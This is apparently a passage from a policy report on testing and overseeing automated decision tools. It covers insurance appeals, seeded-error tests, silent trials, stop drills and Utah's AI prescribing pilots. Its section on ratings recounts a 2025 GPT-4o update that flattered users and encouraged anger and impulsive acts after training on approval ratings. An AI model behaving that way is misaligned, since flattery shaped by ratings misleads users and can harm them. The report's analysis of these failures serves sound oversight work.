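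The reports and notices that did exist were useful. About 27% of devices with one had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the others, although a notice can result from a recall as well as warn of one. Among the recalled devices, the most common recorded problem was how people used the device, which a search for software faults alone would miss.

### Few people appeal

An appeals process can be fair to everyone who uses it and still be misleading, because most people never use it. US health insurance is the clearest example, though the most striking figures about automated denials are allegations.

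In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that more than 90% of coverage denials based on its estimates were reversed on appeal, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that the company relied on so few people appealing. UnitedHealth said the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims proceed and dismissed others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

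KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed government data on Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. In 2023 these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures don't separate automated refusals from those made by a person.

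At these rates, every 1,000 refusals lead to 117 appeals, of which about 96 succeed, and 883 refusals go uncontested. The success rate doesn't show how many of the 883 were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. But if only one in five (an invented figure) of the uncontested refusals was wrong, 177 patients would have gone without care they were entitled to, nearly twice as many as won an appeal.

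To measure its error rate, an insurer therefore has to reopen a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. It may not want to know the rate. According to ProPublica, Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal the denials its doctors signed in batches.

### Ratings that reward flattery

Product feedback can mislead even when many people give it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

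In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained to earn approval can learn to agree too much. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

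A small user trial before the release had also looked positive, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision. After the launch, users posted examples of the model's absurd praise, which were much more informative than a thumbs-up because they showed what the model had written.

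A rating mostly records how someone felt on reading the answer. At the benefits agency, officers might give high marks to a confident half-page summary and never learn that it left out two of the cleaner's employers. If the provider trained the program on those marks, the summaries could become less complete even as their ratings rose. The provider would be safer using ratings to judge whether the program is pleasant to use, and corrected cases to judge whether its answers are right.

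### What makes people report

The best evidence on why staff don't report incidents comes from hospitals and predates current AI tools. In 2006 Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia about incident reporting. Lack of feedback was the barrier both groups named most often (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). More than half of the doctors also said the form took too long. These self-reported reasons may be more flattering than the real ones, but both problems are fairly easy to fix.

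Reports are easiest to file when the software fills in most of the details. A button beside the fraud score could attach the claim number, the score, the program's version and what was on the screen, so the officer would only have to write one sentence about what was wrong. This would also prevent many of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found. The cleaner, who may not know about the program, needs only a phone number to call, and the agency should be responsible for tracing the error to the program.

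Reporters most need protection when a report reveals their own mistake. An officer who admits that she approved ten false alarms without reading the payslips gives the agency valuable information, but she also gives her manager grounds to discipline her. US aviation has addressed this problem since the 1970s through a reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The VA Office of Inspector General cites guidance for hospitals from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI that likewise recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events.

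Nobody can ask an anonymous reporter what happened next. NASA therefore takes names at first, so that its analysts can call for details, and removes them before the report enters the database. The benefits agency could do the same if the team that receives reports doesn't answer to the head of fraud investigations. Protecting claimants mainly means making sure an appeal can't leave them worse off, which is another reason to keep paying them while the agency looks into their cases.

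A visible response takes the most work, because someone has to act on the report before there is a result to share with the officer. A message that only says "Thank you for your feedback" doesn't count. If an officer hears that her report led the agency to find 14 other shift workers and restore their payments, she has a good reason to send the next one. If the agency can't afford staff to read the reports, making them easier to file will only lengthen the queue, and officers who never get an answer will probably stop sending them.

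## Testing safeguards before and during launch

The agency hears the cleaner's complaint only after her payments have stopped. It can find many of the same mistakes before launch by testing its safeguards on invented claimants, so that no real person loses money.

### Testing the model and testing everything around it

Providers usually test the model on its own. For example, a company that sells a fraud-detection program runs it on old claims with known outcomes and counts the wrong flags. An agency that uses the program needs to know how many people wrongly lose money when it is used alongside the agency's officers, reviewer, manual and appeals line. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

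The two tests can favour different tools. Suppose one program gets 5% of claims wrong, but its errors are crude and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 2% of claims end up wrong. A second program gets 4% wrong but gives persuasive reasons for its mistakes, so reviewers catch only 30% of them and 2.8% of claims end up wrong. These invented figures ignore cases where reviewers object to correct decisions. An agency that compared only the programs' own error rates would buy the second and wrongly stop more people's payments.

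Before designing a test, an agency has to decide what it expects of its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels. In a handover, reviewers take over when the tool fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, reviewers and the tool together do better than either alone. The agency can test a handover by switching the tool off, but to show synergy it needs results for reviewers alone, the tool alone and both together.

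### Usability tests

Makers of many medical devices test them with their intended users before asking the FDA for permission to sell them. Early rounds of testing let makers find problems while they can still change the design. For the final round, the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing at least fifteen people from each user group, in realistic conditions, on the tasks where a mistake could hurt someone.

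A test of the fraud program would involve fifteen fraud officers working with a full queue, a ringing phone and the one-page instruction they will have on launch day. The provider's engineers would be poor substitutes because they already know that a score of 91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of fraud. An observer would record where officers hesitate, what they skip and which buttons they can't find.

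Testing with fifteen people is enough to find common problems. If one officer in five would misread the score, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the fifteen will (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If only one in twenty would, the chance is 54%, so a test in which nobody misreads the score is only weak evidence that rarer mistakes won't happen.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. The benefits agency could have the program score claims every night for three months while officers kept choosing cases as before. The agency would learn how many flags to expect each day, and therefore how many reviewers it needs. It might also discover that its wage records often list only one employer, a gap that tests on the provider's tidy historical data could easily miss.

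The agency will learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if somebody investigates it. If the program gives the cleaner a score of 91 and no officer opens her file, the score never counts as an error, even if it is wrong. The agency therefore has to check a random sample of high-scoring claims that its officers did not investigate, and a sample of low-scoring claims to find missed fraud.

During a silent trial in a hospital, when clinicians don't see the tool's results, the tool may flag bleeding on a brain scan that the radiologist has called normal. The hospital should decide before the trial who will review such disagreements and how soon. Same-day review may let the tool slightly affect care during the trial, but it would be difficult to defend leaving a patient untreated to keep the data clean.

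A silent trial also can't show whether people will trust the tool too much, since they never see what it recommends.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for decades. While a security officer watches X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb. Officers get a message whether they flag the picture or miss it, and those who flag it learn that the threat was fictional. Managers can add up the results over weeks or months.

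Without seeds, an airport could hardly measure misses at all, because real bombs are so rare and nobody knows about the ones that got through. A benefits agency has a milder version of the same difficulty. Suppose it thinks its reviewer misses about 30% of the program's errors and wants to know the figure to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of errors she has to face is:

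n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

If 2% of ordinary files contain an error, a reviewer would have to read about 4,050 files to see 81 with errors. At twenty minutes per file, that takes 1,350 hours, and someone else would have to recheck every file to find out which ones were wrong. Reading 81 files seeded with errors takes 27 hours, and the agency already knows what the errors are.

Greater precision requires many more seeded errors. Measuring the miss rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 323. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misses from 30% to 20% with a new screen layout, the agency would need roughly 290 seeded errors for each layout. A small office can reach these numbers by pooling results across reviewers, but the average could then hide one person who never opens a file.

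Files with planted errors measure only how often the reviewer misses an error. To measure how often she objects needlessly, the agency also needs files it knows are correct. If she objects to about 2% of those, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct files.

If the agency mixes 81 files containing planted errors with 729 ordinary files, one file in ten has a planted error, five times the usual rate. People catch more errors when errors are common, so the reviewer's miss rate in the test will probably be lower than in ordinary work. For the same reason, planting an occasional error after launch may keep the reviewer more alert to real mistakes.

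Errors planted to test reviewers also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. An officer will notice a claimant's age recorded as 190 but may still miss that a half-page summary leaves out two employers. Past appeals are a good source of realistic errors. Someone has to replace the planted errors before staff learn to recognise them.

A seeded test claim could do real damage if it altered an actual claimant's file, whereas the gun in the airport test is only an image on a screen. The agency should invent the claimant and keep the record separate from the payment system. If it can't guarantee this separation, it should follow AESIA's advice and run the test outside live use.

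When the reviewer misses a seed, the next step is to find out why. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The reviewer may not have had the payslips on her screen, may not have looked at them, or may not have realised that three employers explained the varying wages. Training would reliably fix only the last of these problems.

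### Trial appeals and stop-button drills

An agency can test its appeals process with volunteers who pose as claimants, much as shops use mystery customers. Each volunteer gets an invented case and the letter a real claimant would get, then tries to get the payments restored. The agency records whether the call handler opens an appeal, how long the volunteer waits, whether the person deciding the case can restore payments, and whether the provider hears about the error. Some volunteers should have limited English or no computer, as some real claimants will.

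If one appeal in ten gets lost, twenty trial appeals have an 88% chance of exposing the problem. They can't show whether real claimants will appeal, because the agency told the volunteers to appeal.

A stop-button drill tests whether staff can switch the tool off and carry on working. The agency picks an ordinary morning, announces a fictional fault and starts a clock. The drill should answer some practical questions:

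- Who may order the stop, and who does it when that person is on holiday?
- How long does it take before no new score reaches an officer?
- What happens to investigations that last night's scores have already started?
- Can officers still choose cases without the program?

If an AI program stops a cleaner's payments at nine o'clock, switching it off at ten won't restore her money, so the agency using it also needs a way to find and reverse recent decisions. And if officers have forgotten how to select cases themselves, managers will be reluctant to switch the program off.

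### Utah's staged release

Even thorough tests leave out some of what real users do. In a staged release, an organisation starts with few people and close checking, then loosens the checks as results come in. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review, physicians review its work in three stages:

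1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

Accounts of the second stage differ slightly. Sunil (2026) writes in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that it covers the first 500 prescriptions, while Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers roughly the next 500 patients. Reviews in this stage are daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

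Use limits make the experiment less risky. The AI treats only adults, prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, leaves severe acne to clinicians and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. Patients also check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician, so a poor choice of cream should be caught fairly quickly. An AI that prescribed heart drugs would need to be tested on far more than 100 closely checked patients.

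Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with about 4%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 100 patients is under 2%. A first stage with no disagreements would therefore be a reason to check how carefully the physicians were reading the recommendations.

Utah had already used this staged approach in another pilot. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

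In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had gone ahead with the pilot without consulting the board, and recommended suspending it immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every renewal.

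That answer assumes that the physicians catch the AI's mistakes, which the early results, though reassuring, can't confirm. About three months in, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its reported disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. TechTarget reports that after five months, clinicians had agreed with the AI in most cases. But a high agreement rate could mean either that the AI was right or that busy doctors went along with it. Adding a few test renewals that should be rejected, such as one for a drug that interacts badly with the patient's new medicine, would help show which.

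The renewals pilot was still in its first phase after five months. The state requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, which is a better condition than a patient count alone. A count determines how much evidence there will be, but somebody still has to decide in advance what it must show.

### What an error-free start would prove

Even if the first 100 patients in the acne pilot all get a suitable prescription, the AI's true error rate could still be about 3%. A tool that is wrong in 3% of cases has roughly a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰). Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3 ÷ n after n cases with no errors.

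The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If the physicians catch only 70% of bad prescriptions, the limits rise.

| Cases with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be much lower. But an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for acne cream, especially if the alternative is a long wait or no treatment, but the same error rate would probably be too high for a tool that can stop people's rent money.

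The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that the tool stays the same. People who sign up in the first week may be younger or have simpler problems. If the provider updates the model after patient 300, the earlier cases are much weaker evidence about the new version, and the organisation should consider returning to the previous stage.

Weekly sampling is slow to find rare errors. If 0.5% of prescriptions had errors and a physician checked 20 a week (both figures are invented), the physician would come across one error every ten weeks on average. The third stage therefore depends heavily on patients reporting problems.

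### Measures after launch

Once the fraud program is live, the agency can track four figures, all of which staff can improve without making anyone safer.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How people game it | A check on the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides by case type | Reviewers have stopped questioning flags on shift workers | They reject a few harmless flags to look independent | A second person rereads some overrides and some approvals |
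| Review time | Reviewers approve files in seconds | They leave a file open during lunch | Logs of whether they opened the payslips |
| Seeded errors caught | Attention or skill is declining | Staff warn each other, or managers plant easy errors | Someone outside the team chooses and replaces the seeds |
| Time to resolve reports | Complaints are piling up | Staff close reports early or relabel appeals as feedback | The clock runs until payments resume, and the agency asks claimants whether the problem is solved |

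The agency needs to break overrides down by case type because the total can hide a problem in one group. If reviewers reject 5% of all flags but almost none of those on people with several employers, such as the cleaner, review gives those people little protection. The agency also needs a random sample of finished cases to estimate how many errors remain, since none of the four figures measures that directly.

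Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Targets for careful review can also backfire, because a quota of overrides can lead reviewers to override outputs unnecessarily. It is safer to use these figures to decide where to look for problems, and not to set bonuses.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how many prescription renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, what users complained about, and what happened in a random sample of cases. Separating denials from acceptances is sensible because a wrong denial could leave someone without blood pressure medicine. Before the AI handles a request, Doctronic must also tell the user how to complain to the state.

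### When to pause a tool

An agency should write down its reasons for pausing a tool before launch, when nobody yet has a success to defend. The benefits agency might use these (the numbers are invented, and an agency whose errors do more harm would need stricter ones):

- **Pause the same day** if a wrongful flag costs someone their home, if a stop order fails, or if the provider changes the model without notice.
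- **Pause if four or more final decisions are wrong in a weekly random sample of 100.** If the true error rate is an acceptable 1%, this will happen by chance about once a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the agency has a 74% chance of noticing in the first week.
- **Pause if reviewers miss 33 or more of 81 seeded errors.** A team that normally misses 30% would do this badly only about 3% of the time.
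- **Pause new investigations if any claimant has waited more than two working days** for someone to look at a report of stopped payments.

A stricter threshold catches problems sooner but interrupts a good tool more often, and managers who have seen several false alarms may start ignoring the rule. A pause should be easier to order than a restart. The reviewer or the appeals team could be allowed to stop new flags, while only the official who accepted the risk could restart them, after giving reasons in writing.

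Utah's Department of Commerce says the state has "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. That authority is useful only if the state can tell when Doctronic has missed one, and the state depends partly on the company for the evidence.

### Who checks the checkers

The cheapest independent check is a review by a colleague who didn't build or buy the tool, which the US federal practices require. Besides commenting on the finished assessment, she could choose the seeded errors, listen to the trial appeals and see the raw results before the project team summarises them. She would still need to report to a manager other than the one who wants the launch.

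In the EU, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the AI Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including those for public benefits, the provider does this check itself. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the requirements into a list of questions for a hiring tool. They note that a provider who builds on another company's general-purpose model may lack the technical information to answer these questions. The employer then has trouble overseeing the tool, and applicants bear the consequences.

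A conformity assessment also concerns the product the provider sells. It can confirm that the fraud program shows payslips beside the score, but it does not require assessors to visit the benefits office and check whether a reviewer with sixty files to clear by five o'clock has time to read them.

European standards are meant to make these checks more uniform. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Besides the draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. But the standards are late, which is partly why the EU postponed the high-risk duties, and for now providers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight requires. Even a finished standard may not set a minimum catch rate,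 because the tolerable number of misses depends on how much harm each one does.

Outside auditors can be more independent if they collect some of the evidence themselves. Doctronic's five-month results came from its own physicians' reviews of a small number of cases, and the state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the later pilots include outside evaluators from the start. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets state-vetted auditors receive de-identified patient data to check the company's statistics. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability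 for harm, which gives the company its own reason to find errors early.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review. A company could pass every check in its state agreement and still might need that review.

If an auditor at the benefits agency receives only the project team's spreadsheet, she can check little beyond its arithmetic. To test the safeguards, she should draw her own sample of closed cases, insert deliberate errors of her own, and call the appeals line without identifying herself.
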